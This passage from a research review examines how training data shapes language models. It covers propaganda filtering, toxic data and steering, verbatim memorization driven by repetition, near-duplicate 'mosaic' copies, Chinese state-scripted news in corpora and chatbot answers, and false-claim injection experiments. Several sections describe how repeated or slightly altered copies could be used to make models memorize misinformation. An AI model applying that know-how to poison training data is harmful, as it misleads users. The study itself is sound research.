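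One objection is that this filtering builds a political judgement into the model. The domain lists partly reflect decisions by governments and regulators, although the EU's General Court has upheld the EU ban. The topic filter raises a harder problem. It selects documents by subject, regardless of accuracy or viewpoint, so it could delete an independent Russian journalist's report on the war or a gay Russian's memoir along with the propaganda. It also treats Russian differently from every other language, including those in which other governments publish propaganda.

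Leaving the text in also has political effects. Nearly all the Russian state media pages in FineWeb-2 come from government-controlled outlets, so an unfiltered corpus gives more weight to whoever publishes most. A narrower filter could match pages against known propaganda articles, as CSMaP did with Chinese state news. It would remove close copies and keep unrelated articles on the same subjects, but it would miss new propaganda.

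Bergmanis and colleagues tested TildeOpen's language skills, knowledge, translation and memorization. These tests can't show whether the filter made the model less likely to repeat propaganda.

### Whether to remove harmful text

Developers filter out harmful text on the assumption that a model trained on less of it will produce less of it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that some toxic text can make a model easier to correct afterwards. They trained models with about one billion parameters each on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

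Their explanation concerns how a model represents concepts. Inside a model, a concept such as toxicity roughly corresponds to a direction in a space of many dimensions. If there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as:

**entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j**

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the concepts' directions, each with length 1, so the value is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. In a tiny artificial model, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as its examples became more common. If toxicity overlaps less with other concepts, developers can suppress it with less damage to the rest of the model.

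The researchers suppressed toxic output by steering, which shifts some of the model's internal values away from toxicity while it writes. They gave each model two sets of test prompts, and Perspective API rated the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. The last column shows how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
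|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but with weak steering it was less toxic at almost the same prediction loss. The advantage is less clear with stronger steering. The 4chan model's lowest toxicity scores came with a much higher loss, and at a loss of about 2.85 it was less toxic than the clean model on only one set of prompts. With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and it rose again at higher percentages.

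The benefit also depended on the correction method. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, gave a ToxiGen score of 27.5 with 10% 4chan data and 38.9 without it. With ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the scores were 37.6 and 39.3.

Filtering may work differently for knowledge than for toxicity. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons from pretraining data, and they recommend this as a safeguard for models that anyone can download and modify. They argue that later training usually doesn't remove unwanted knowledge thoroughly. A user who downloads a model can also switch off steering, which would leave the 4chan model in its more toxic form.

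*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explains why a model might still learn to refuse requests about a subject filtered out of its training data. If developers have removed medical text, the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is harder to recognise because the words in toxic text also occur in harmless text.

Others would keep some harmful material but change its context. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a program that produced more than 100 billion tokens by rewriting unsafe pages to explain their risks. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that models trained on a rewritten corpus were much less toxic, wrote slightly worse, and did almost as well on other tasks. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) agrees that toxic text can help a model learn what to avoid, but warns that developers may still need to filter out especially harmful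 examples of AI behaviour.

The 4chan result is a weak argument for keeping fringe text in general. The best share of 4chan text, 10%, is about 200 times the estimated share of extremist and hateful documents in Dolma. Abusive language is also easier to recognise from its wording than a false claim in a fluent news article, so exposure to propaganda might not make it easier to suppress. The experiment varied the amount of 4chan text, not the number of copies of each post, so it gives no reason to train a model on 300 copies of one post, even if thousands of different posts might help it recognise toxicity.

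## How repetition leads to verbatim memorization

Every copy of a text that survives filtering and deduplication can become another training example, and a model trained on enough copies may learn to reproduce long passages of it word for word. This ability is called verbatim memorization. Stanford's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes a well-known example from December 2023, when the New York Times sued OpenAI and filed a 127-page exhibit of GPT-4 continuing its articles almost exactly from their opening sentences.

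### Testing whether a model can recite a text

The usual test works the same way. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a passage extractable with k tokens of context if two conditions hold:

- In the training data, the passage directly follows some string of k tokens.
- Given that string, the model produces the passage when it picks the most likely token at every step.

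If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

Carlini and colleagues counted text as memorized only if the model reproduced 50 tokens, or about 25 words, exactly. A single wrong token counts as a failure, so the test can miss text that a model reproduces almost perfectly. Some passages with thousands of copies failed only because the model changed unimportant characters.

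The test can also count passages as memorized when any good model could guess them, such as a sequence of numbers. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on the data containing them. Most of the second model's successes therefore reflected memorization rather than guessing.

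### Why repetition strengthens a memory

During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is a penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability:

**loss for one token = −log(probability of the actual next token)**

The training software calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the model's values, or weights, would affect the loss, and then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A second copy of a text contains the same tokens in the same order, so it tends to push the weights in a similar direction. Each further copy makes the same continuation more likely.

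Small increases in the probability of each token compound over a long passage. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9 and picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it reproduces the whole passage only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 0.99 per token, it does so 61% of the time.

Other training text can undo this learning. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied this in Pythia, a family of open models with published training data and intermediate versions. They split the effect of each update on a given text into three factors:

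**change in loss = −(sensitivity of the text × size of the update × alignment)**

Alignment runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the update also improves the model's predictions for the text, and negative if it makes them worse.

| Texts in the one-billion-parameter model | Alignment with updates from the text itself | Alignment with updates from other data |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized, more than 5 copies | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative for most of training |
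| Memorized, up to 5 copies | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Not memorized | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Training on other data kept weakening the model's memory of the heavily repeated texts, and new copies restored it. Memory of the rare memorized texts weakened little, which may explain how a model can memorize a text from only a few copies. The evidence is limited because Eichin and colleagues examined only 32 texts per group and simulated the updates at saved points in training.

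### Copy count, model size and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues measured memorization in GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. Because a random sample would have contained almost no heavily repeated text, they grouped sequences into many narrow ranges by number of copies, up to about 900, and drew 1,000 sequences from each range.

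The share of extractable sequences rose roughly with the logarithm of the copy count:

**share extractable ≈ a + b × log(copies)**

The constants a and b depend on the model and the prompts. Under this relation, going from 10 copies to 20 raises the share about as much as going from 400 to 800. The relation can't hold indefinitely, since the share can't exceed 100%.

Model size had a similar effect, with a tenfold increase adding 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also revealed more memorization. The largest model completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. A model can therefore fail to reproduce text it has memorized if the prompt is short.

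These percentages come from a sample full of repeated text. Carlini and colleagues estimated from a random sample that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) studied how often models generate sequences from their training data. A sequence with 10 copies in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. At that rate, ten copies of one text would produce about 100 times as much verbatim output as ten different texts with one copy each.

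The two relations have different shapes because Carlini and colleagues counted how many texts a model could complete from a prompt, while Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a model generated them.

### Memorization after deduplication

Carlini and colleagues also tested the three models that Lee and colleagues had trained on the original and deduplicated versions of C4. Of the sequences that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original C4, the model trained without repeated passages had memorized 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the original.

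Deduplication reduced memorization of sequences with up to about 100 copies, but not of those with more. Sequences that had originally appeared at least 408 times were still the most likely to be memorized. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the software missed some near-duplicates. If it misses the same share of copies in every group, the most copied texts will have the most copies left.

Meta's OPT models, trained on deduplicated data that partly overlaps with the Pile, had memorized far less of the Pile. Even the 66-billion-parameter version could complete a smaller share of it than the smallest GPT-Neo. Careful deduplication or the differences in data may explain this, but Carlini and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

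### Inserting texts a known number of times

Heavily repeated texts also differ from other texts in content. In tests of T5, a family of Google models trained on C4, Carlini and colleagues found that sequences with about 140 copies were memorized more often than sequences with 159 to 196. The first group consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict. Researchers can separate the effect of repetition from the effect of content by assigning copy counts to texts at random.

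In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) took book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions, and inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times into a web corpus. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, along with matching models trained without the insertions.

The larger models memorized texts from fewer copies. With the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus memorized less on nearly all tests. Timing also mattered, at least for the smaller models. By the end of training, they had forgotten inserted texts that appeared only in the first quarter, but they remembered more than usual when the texts appeared only in the last quarter.

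These results make it hard to name a number of copies at which a text becomes memorized. If only a text's share of the corpus mattered, 256 copies in 100 billion tokens would be equivalent to 38,400 copies in 15 trillion, the training size Wei and colleagues give for Llama 3. Yet Llama 3.1 405B reproduced an RT article that Common Crawl had captured at least 17 times in 2023. That model is about 50 times larger than the largest one in Hubble, and the article may have had other copies.

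A later experiment supports the logarithmic relation. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, inserted book excerpts 1 to 128 times into about 100 billion tokens, mostly from FineWeb. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on this data and counted a 32-token passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it after a 100-token prompt.

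In ordinary training, extraction grew with the logarithm of the number of repetitions and then levelled off. Overall, the model had memorized only about 1% of the 337,200 passages tested, partly because most came from the middle of an excerpt and it memorized the beginnings much better. Tests that start from an article's opening sentence, as DFRLab's did, may therefore show more memorization than tests that start in the middle.

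*FictionalQA* (2025) calls the effect of repetition the most widely corroborated result in research on memorization. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) again finds a link with model size: the amount of information a model can memorize grows in proportion to its number of parameters. It also finds that models tend to memorize less frequent sequences later in training.

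### Copies that differ by a few words

Most of these experiments used exact copies, but reposts often differ slightly. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye tested whether altered copies reinforce one another, an effect they call mosaic memory.

The first version of *Mosaic Memory* (2024) generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens and inserted each one 10 times into a collection of books. One copy of each passage was exact, and the other nine had some tokens replaced with plausible alternatives from a second language model. An existing 1.3-billion-parameter model was then trained further on the books.

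They measured memorization by testing whether the model's predictions could distinguish these passages from 100 similar ones that were not in its training data. The score in the table is the chance that this test ranks a randomly chosen inserted passage as more familiar than a randomly chosen new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies of each passage | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 exact copy | 0.59 |
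| 1 exact copy and 9 with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| 1 exact copy and 9 with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| 10 exact copies | 0.90 |

Copies with four tokens replaced caused almost as much memorization as exact copies. If the four changes were evenly spaced, a search for repeated 50-token passages would miss these copies.

The final version, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), covers four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. For each kind of alteration, the researchers found how many exact copies would have produced the same score. Dividing by the number of altered copies gives the value of one:

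**value of an altered copy = equivalent number of exact copies ÷ number of altered copies**

A value of 1 means that the altered copy counts as much as an exact one. With 10% of the tokens replaced, the values were 0.60 to 0.65 across the models. With half replaced, they were still 0.13 to 0.19.

The next table gives the results for GPT-Neo 1.3B. Its last column applies them to an article reposted 300 times, assuming the values stay the same for larger numbers of copies, which the researchers did not test.

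| Change to each copy | Value of one copy | 300 reposts would equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 | 249 exact copies |
| 10 random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 | 210 |
| 10% of tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 | 195 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 | 102 |
| 50% of tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.19 | 57 |
| Paraphrased by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 | 39 |

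Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Replacing 10% of the tokens with random ones, which damages the meaning of a passage, still gave a value of 0.54. The GPT-4o paraphrases had a higher value than the Llama paraphrases, probably because they kept more of the original wording.

### Why altered reposts matter more after deduplication

A repost with a new headline, byline or menu still contains an exact copy of every unchanged paragraph, so each of those paragraphs should count as a full repetition toward memorization. If synonym-swapping software changes one word in ten, the rewrite could still contribute about 0.6 times as much as an exact copy, even though FineWeb's deduplication would rarely match it to the original.

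Without deduplication, exact copies cause more memorization than altered ones. Deduplication can reverse this because it removes exact duplicates but can miss altered copies. If 300 slightly different reposts all escape it, they could have nearly the effect of 200 exact copies.

That estimate is rough, because the study used short artificial passages, 10 copies of each and further training on a small set of books. In full pretraining, the copies would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. Shilov and colleagues still warn that someone could use slightly varied copies to make models memorize misinformation or biased opinions.

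### Altered copies in real corpora

Altered copies are common in real training data. In the 2024 version of their paper, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the duplicated sequences in the Pile had at least one additional copy with no more than four tokens replaced, and 10% had as many altered copies as exact ones.

Carlini and colleagues counted only exact copies in the Pile. Some texts in their low-count groups probably had altered copies too, so the models may have needed more exposure to memorize them than the counts suggest.

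For the 2026 version, the researchers searched SlimPajama, a corpus whose builders had already removed near-duplicate documents. They chose 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, scanned 5% of the corpus and scaled up the counts. On average, each sequence had about 4,000 further copies that differed by at most 14 edits, and more than 20,000 that differed by at most 50.

The researchers chose heavily repeated sequences, so these numbers don't describe typical text. Some of the copies came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ in little more than the name. The search didn't measure how many of the copies were scraped reposts or fringe text.

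Related text can also affect memorization, even if it isn't a copy. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) links a passage's memorization to how often its eight-token sequences occur elsewhere in the data.

### Counterfactual memorization

Extraction tests do not show which document a model learned a passage from. Counterfactual memorization measures the effect of a single document by comparing models trained with and without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as:

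**memorization of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x**

Accuracy is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. A common phrase scores near zero because models learn it from many other documents. A report of an unusual event can score high if it contains details found nowhere else.

For each of three corpora, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 of the models were trained on any given document, and about 300 were not. This design avoided training two new models for every document, which would be impractical.

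In the news corpus RealNews, an old all-capitals announcement scored 0.65, a report about a suspended student scored 0.28, and a template article on stock options scored 0.04. Among the roughly 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39).

This is consistent with the finding that repetition increases recitation. If a document has one other copy, a model trained without the document still has a 25% chance of seeing that copy. With ten other copies, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Removing a single repost from a set of 300 would therefore change almost nothing, even if the whole set had a large effect.

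To measure the effect of a republishing network, researchers would have to remove all its copies of a text at once. Wei and colleagues made this kind of comparison by training models with and without whole sets of inserted copies.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how training on one document affects a model's predictions for another. For an Associated Press story about former Pope Benedict XVI and a nearly identical version on a different website, training on one version raised accuracy on the other by 12 percentage points. A model can therefore get better at predicting an original article by training on a repost, without training on the original.

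*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes a test that needs fewer resources and compares one trained model with one reference model. The test counts a piece of code as memorized if only the trained model reproduces it almost exactly. Between 0.3% and 1.0% of the samples met this standard.

### Recitation, belief and influence

Researchers can test for memorization by giving a model the opening of a propaganda article and checking whether it reproduces the rest. A model that recites the article won't necessarily affirm its claim, and might call it false if asked directly. Fact-checkers and archivists also reproduce propaganda, so a model may have learned both the text and its rebuttal.

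Experiments with inserted text show that a model can memorize words without being able to use what they imply. Wei and colleagues inserted chats between users with assigned personalities. The models memorized the chats but did little better than chance at matching a username to one of ten personalities. In the reverse task, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the correct username 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies.

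A text can also affect a model that cannot recite it. In one set of Hubble models, Wikipedia passages with four copies were measurably easier to predict than unseen passages, but differences in exact recitation appeared only at 16 copies. However, Kandpal and colleagues found that existing methods for detecting memorized sequences did barely better than chance on sequences that occurred only once.

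Many texts can together shape a model even if no single one leaves a detectable trace. Zhang and colleagues found that, for most new texts, no single training document had more than a tiny effect on the model's predictions, because models learn patterns that many documents share. Reliable Recent News may therefore have influenced the model even though DFRLab failed to extract the site's articles from it.

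## Chinese state-scripted news traced from newspapers to chatbot answers

Researchers who study copied propaganda need to test a model's answers as well as what it has memorized. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and five colleagues did both for Chinese state news in a CSMaP study published in Nature in 2026. They traced the news from newspapers into an open training corpus, then looked for its effects in commercial chatbots.

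### One script in dozens of newspapers

China's Publicity Department, which oversees the media for the Communist Party, and other central bodies sometimes write news articles themselves and direct newspapers to print them. Both party and commercial newspapers carry these scripts. In a sample of 46 newspapers, some scripts appeared in at least 30 on the same day. The result resembles a republishing network, except that the newspapers copy under orders and have their own editors and readers.

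Outsiders have no list of the scripts. In an earlier project, Waight, Yin Yuan and colleagues searched about 10 million newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 and identified 530,694, or about 5%, that probably came from a script. For the Nature study, the researchers added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the party's study app. Removing duplicates and cleaning the data left about 622,000 articles.

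Users of the app know that its content is official, but newspaper readers may not realise that the government wrote an article. The researchers call both kinds of text state-coordinated media. Much of it covers routine matters, such as an interest rate cut, a holiday schedule, or President Xi Jinping's condolences after a Russian airliner caught fire. Most of the official news in the study is neither extremist nor invented.

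### Matching the articles to CulturaX

The researchers compared these articles with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX. They used cosine similarity, which, if no five-word sequence occurs twice in the same text, equals:

**similarity = shared five-word sequences ÷ √(sequences in text A × sequences in text B)**

A pair counted as a match if its score was at least 0.2. If a web page with 10,000 sequences contains a complete copy of an article with 400, the score is 400 ÷ √(400 × 10,000) = 0.2, so the pair matches. Its Jaccard similarity is only 0.04, far too low for FineWeb's deduplication to flag. But two texts of 400 sequences each also match if they have just 80 in common, so a matching pair may share only a few paragraphs.

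Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs for signs that one text had copied the other or that both had copied a third. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. The rates were higher for higher-scoring pairs.

The 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, all remained after the builders deduplicated the corpus. The table compares this share with figures for other sources.

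| Chinese documents in CulturaX | Share |
|---|---|
| Text matches state-coordinated media | 1.64% |
| Address is on a mainland government domain | 1.65% |
| Text matches Chinese Wikipedia | 0.13% |
| Address is on Wikipedia | 0.04% |

The researchers' best-known comparison, that state-coordinated text is about 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia, comes from dividing the first row by the last. This compares text found anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. Counting matching text for both, wherever it appears, gives a fairer ratio of about 12.

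Between 3.3% and 24% of documents that mention political leaders or institutions matched, depending on the search terms. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Some of the political searches favoured official prose. To find documents about meetings of the party's Central Committee, for example, the researchers required three formal terms to appear together, and a critical blog post might not use all three.

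### Where the matched text appeared

Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain, compared with 7.6% of all Chinese documents in CulturaX. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer, as well as a site for reading fiction, each with more than 1,500 matches. These could be content farms or repurposed domains, but the researchers did not investigate why the sites carried such text. The ten sites supplied about 21,400 of the 3.1 million matches, so the text was spread across many sites.

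The other 88%, about 2.7 million documents, were not necessarily scraped reposts, because most matched documents share only some passages with a state-coordinated article. Officials, companies and schools also repeat standard party phrases without copying any particular article. The researchers think this repetition explains more of the matches than the crawling of newspapers that must print the scripts. Their list of news sites also left out universities and non-governmental organisations, so a university that posted a speech by Xi would count among the 88%.

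The 12% figure is stronger evidence about filtering. Blocking every government and news site on the researchers' lists would have removed only about an eighth of the matched documents, however the text reached other sites. Searching by web address, the method behind WorldStateMedia, would also miss most of this text.

### What commercial models could recite

Outsiders cannot search OpenAI's or Anthropic's training data, so the researchers tested whether five of the companies' models could complete phrases from state-coordinated media. They statistically selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished this text from the rest of CulturaX. As a control, they chose a similar set of common phrases from other documents.

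They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the original:

**normalized edit distance = characters to insert, delete or replace ÷ length of the longer text**

A phrase counted as memorized if the distance was below 0.4, so almost two fifths of the characters could be wrong. This is much looser than the exact 50-token match that Carlini and colleagues required. The models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, at least as high a share as in the control set. Lowering the limit to 0.2 roughly halved the rates.

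The researchers tested whether political slogans are easy to guess by measuring how many different ways each ten-word opening continued in a 5% sample of CulturaX. The state-coordinated openings had more varied continuations, so they should have been harder to complete than the control phrases, many of which were fixed notices about copyright or reprinting.

The researchers suggest that models recalled the state-coordinated phrases because the government repeats them so often, but their own counts give little support for this. In the CulturaX sample, the median control opening appeared 3,469 times and the median state-coordinated one only 89 times, so repetition there doesn't explain the difference in recall. Commercial developers may have filtered out the copyright notices, or their data may contain more state news than CulturaX does.

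A slogan can also appear in thousands of documents, so reciting one doesn't show that a model trained on any particular article. For a stricter test, the researchers took 6,499 articles whose scripts had appeared in at least 30 newspapers on the same day, and randomly selected three consecutive sentences from each. They gave models the first half of each passage, and at least one model completed the rest closely enough to count as a match in 37 cases, or about 0.6%. Claude 3 Opus completed 26 of them, more than any other model.

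In some of these successes, the model may have learned a template rather than the specific text. Xi's condolences after the airliner fire and after an explosion in Beirut have nearly the same wording, so a model that had learned one could complete the other. A template is a less likely explanation for Opus's reproduction of the second half of a passage on training legal officials, which had no errors. Neither result shows whether a model learned the text from a newspaper, a government site or a repost.

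### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, further training on Chinese documents. They chose it partly because its original training data contained very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with a different set of documents:

- scripted newspaper articles
- other articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
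- CulturaX documents of similar length that shared little or no text with state-coordinated media

Each version trained on up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens. The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 examples and used mostly English instructions to teach each copy to answer questions. They asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of the base model, which had received only the instruction training, and chose the one more favourable to China. If GPT-4o chose the copy's answers 50% of the time, that would mean no difference.

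After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but less so. The table summarises the answers to one question after the full 64,000 examples.

| Further training | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, because power is concentrated in the central government |
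| CulturaX documents | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

The contrast is sometimes less clear. When the researchers asked whether local elections in China were fair, the version trained on CulturaX documents answered yes and wrongly described a multi-party system.

The main result held when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. It weakened when they translated the instruction training into Chinese, so the effect of the same news articles depends partly on the training that follows.

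The experiment gives good evidence that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but weaker evidence of how much it shifts a commercial chatbot's. In the peer review file published with the CSMaP study, one referee objected that the result was unsurprising because the small model was trained almost entirely on propaganda, whereas commercial models train on huge mixtures that also include neutral and critical text. The researchers replied that the experiment was only suggestive, which was why they had paired it with tests of commercial models.

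At CulturaX's rate, a model would train on about 60 other Chinese documents for every matched one, whereas the experimental model trained on no other Chinese documents. The scripted news also came at the end of pretraining, when it probably has more influence. The researchers advise caution for this reason in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026). But CulturaX contains about 75 times as many matched documents as the roughly 41,500 scripted articles used in the experiment, so a smaller effect per document could still add up in full pretraining.

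Repetition may also explain part of the gap between scripted and other news. The researchers removed duplicates from both sets, but the 6,499 most widely printed articles in the scripted set came from only 1,788 groups of similar texts. If the other news contained fewer near-copies, the model trained on scripted news may have changed more because its training data repeated the same wording more often, not only because the scripts praised the government more.

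### The same questions in Chinese and English

The extra training affected answers in Chinese most. Its effect was also stronger in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, than in languages such as Spanish. If commercial models learned from similar text, they should also be more favourable to China when users write in Chinese.

In a first test, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that both were in one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer came from which prompt, chose the one that was more positive about the country, leader or institution in question. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

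The researchers then used language models as judges to test more questions and chatbots.

| Model | Answers to Chinese prompts judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

A comparison with human ratings suggested that the judges' errors had little effect on these results. Each company's larger model showed the larger gap. This fits the finding that larger models memorize more, but larger models also differ in many other ways.

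The pattern also held for 952 questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. The researchers estimated that only 1.7% of Chinese conversations in the WildChat collection began with a prompt about Chinese politics. About half of these prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, so a slanted answer could end up in text that the user passes on.

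### The comparison of 37 countries

For the last study, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, so that one government has an unusually large influence on text in that language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about the countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language. They then compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

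In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In countries with the freest press, the national-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so. The pattern was weaker for questions about leaders, perhaps because the models often avoid judging politicians.

The models in the Nature study were old by the time it appeared. According to Good Authority, the researchers repeated the test on GPT-5.5, OpenAI's latest model at the time, and found the same pattern in 38 countries.

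### Other explanations for the language gap

Chinese prompts made little difference to GPT-3.5's ratings when the question was not about China, which is evidence against the explanation that a model simply writes more warmly in some languages. In the 37-country study, the researchers made a similar check by asking about the United States and China in each national language. They generally did not find the same link with press freedom, although languages from countries with less free media produced somewhat warmer answers about China.

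Differences in what people write in each language are harder to rule out. Chinese writers may praise their government out of conviction or caution, and censors delete criticism. Both would make Chinese text more favourable to the government without anyone copying a script. Further training on CulturaX documents unrelated to state-coordinated media also made Llama 2 more favourable to China, so ordinary Chinese text probably contributes to the gap. The researchers count censorship as part of state media control, but a study of copying has to treat it as a separate cause.

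Press freedom also varies with other national characteristics. Several of the countries with the least free media, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, have languages with little text on the web. A model may have less information about local scandals in Turkmen than in English because few people have written about them in Turkmen, and this could produce milder answers even without propaganda. Asking about the United States would not reveal this problem.

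A smaller test in the CSMaP study, on childhood vaccination schedules, shows that language can have such an effect without propaganda. The researchers asked models when children should receive each dose, in the languages of 59 countries. When a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o answered with that country's schedule an estimated 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and 16.8% of the time if 98% did. A government can therefore influence answers in its language just by being the main source of text on a subject.

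Training after pretraining could also create a language gap if developers train a model mainly in English to give balanced political answers and that training works less well in other languages. The 37-country pattern largely persisted when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language, so it does not depend on English alone. But Spanish may also receive more of this training than Turkmen does. Nobody outside OpenAI can test this explanation by removing the later training from GPT-4o and asking the questions again.

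Models from different developers can answer differently even in the same language. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model, gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o to 99% of the researchers' questions, in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek's training data, later training and legal obligations all differ from OpenAI's, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

The researchers accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state media control best explains all six together. This is a reasonable general account of how governments influence models. The evidence is much weaker for the narrower claim that republishing the same scripts caused the gap, because the audits compare whole languages. The researchers also report no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence language models.

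### The effect of additional copies

The Llama experiment varied the amount and kind of text, but not how many times each text was repeated. To test the effect of repetition, researchers could train one model on 6,400 different scripted articles and another on 64 copies each of 100 of those articles, with both sets mixed into the same ordinary Chinese text. If the second model's answers changed more, repetition would be the likely reason. If the first model's answers changed more, variety would matter more than the number of copies.

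With the newspaper data, the researchers could test memorization more easily by checking whether models recite scripts that appeared in 40 newspapers more often than scripts that appeared in five. They tested long passages only from the most widely printed group. This comparison would still need care, because the most widely printed scripts probably concern the most important events, which many other websites also cover.

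## How repeated text changes what a model asserts

A model trained on many copies of a text may learn to recite it, become more likely to assert its claim when a user asks about the subject, or reflect its outlook in answers to questions the text doesn't cover. These effects can occur separately, since a model can recite a text without asserting that its claim is true.

The memorization experiments measured whether models recited text inserted into their training data. The CSMaP experiment with Llama 2 measured the model's outlook by comparing answers to general questions about China. Newer experiments test how often a false claim has to appear in training data before a model repeats it.

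### Mixing true and false statements

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) paired well-known facts with plausible false answers. For example, the false answer for the fastest animal was the tiger instead of the cheetah, and for the atomic number of gold it was 78 instead of 79. They expressed each version in several styles, including news, forum posts and academic prose.

They then continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, only on text about 52 of these facts. False versions made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the text. Each model trained on at most 12 million tokens, or about 240,000 per fact.

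The researchers defined a model's "belief" as its preference between the two answers:

**preference = log P(correct answer) − log P(false answer)**

If a model gives "cheetah" a probability of 0.6 and "tiger" 0.2, the result is log 3, or about 1.1. A negative result means that the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the correct one. The researchers also had the models write answers and counted how many were correct, false or neither.

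| False versions in the training text | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and about 64% at most |

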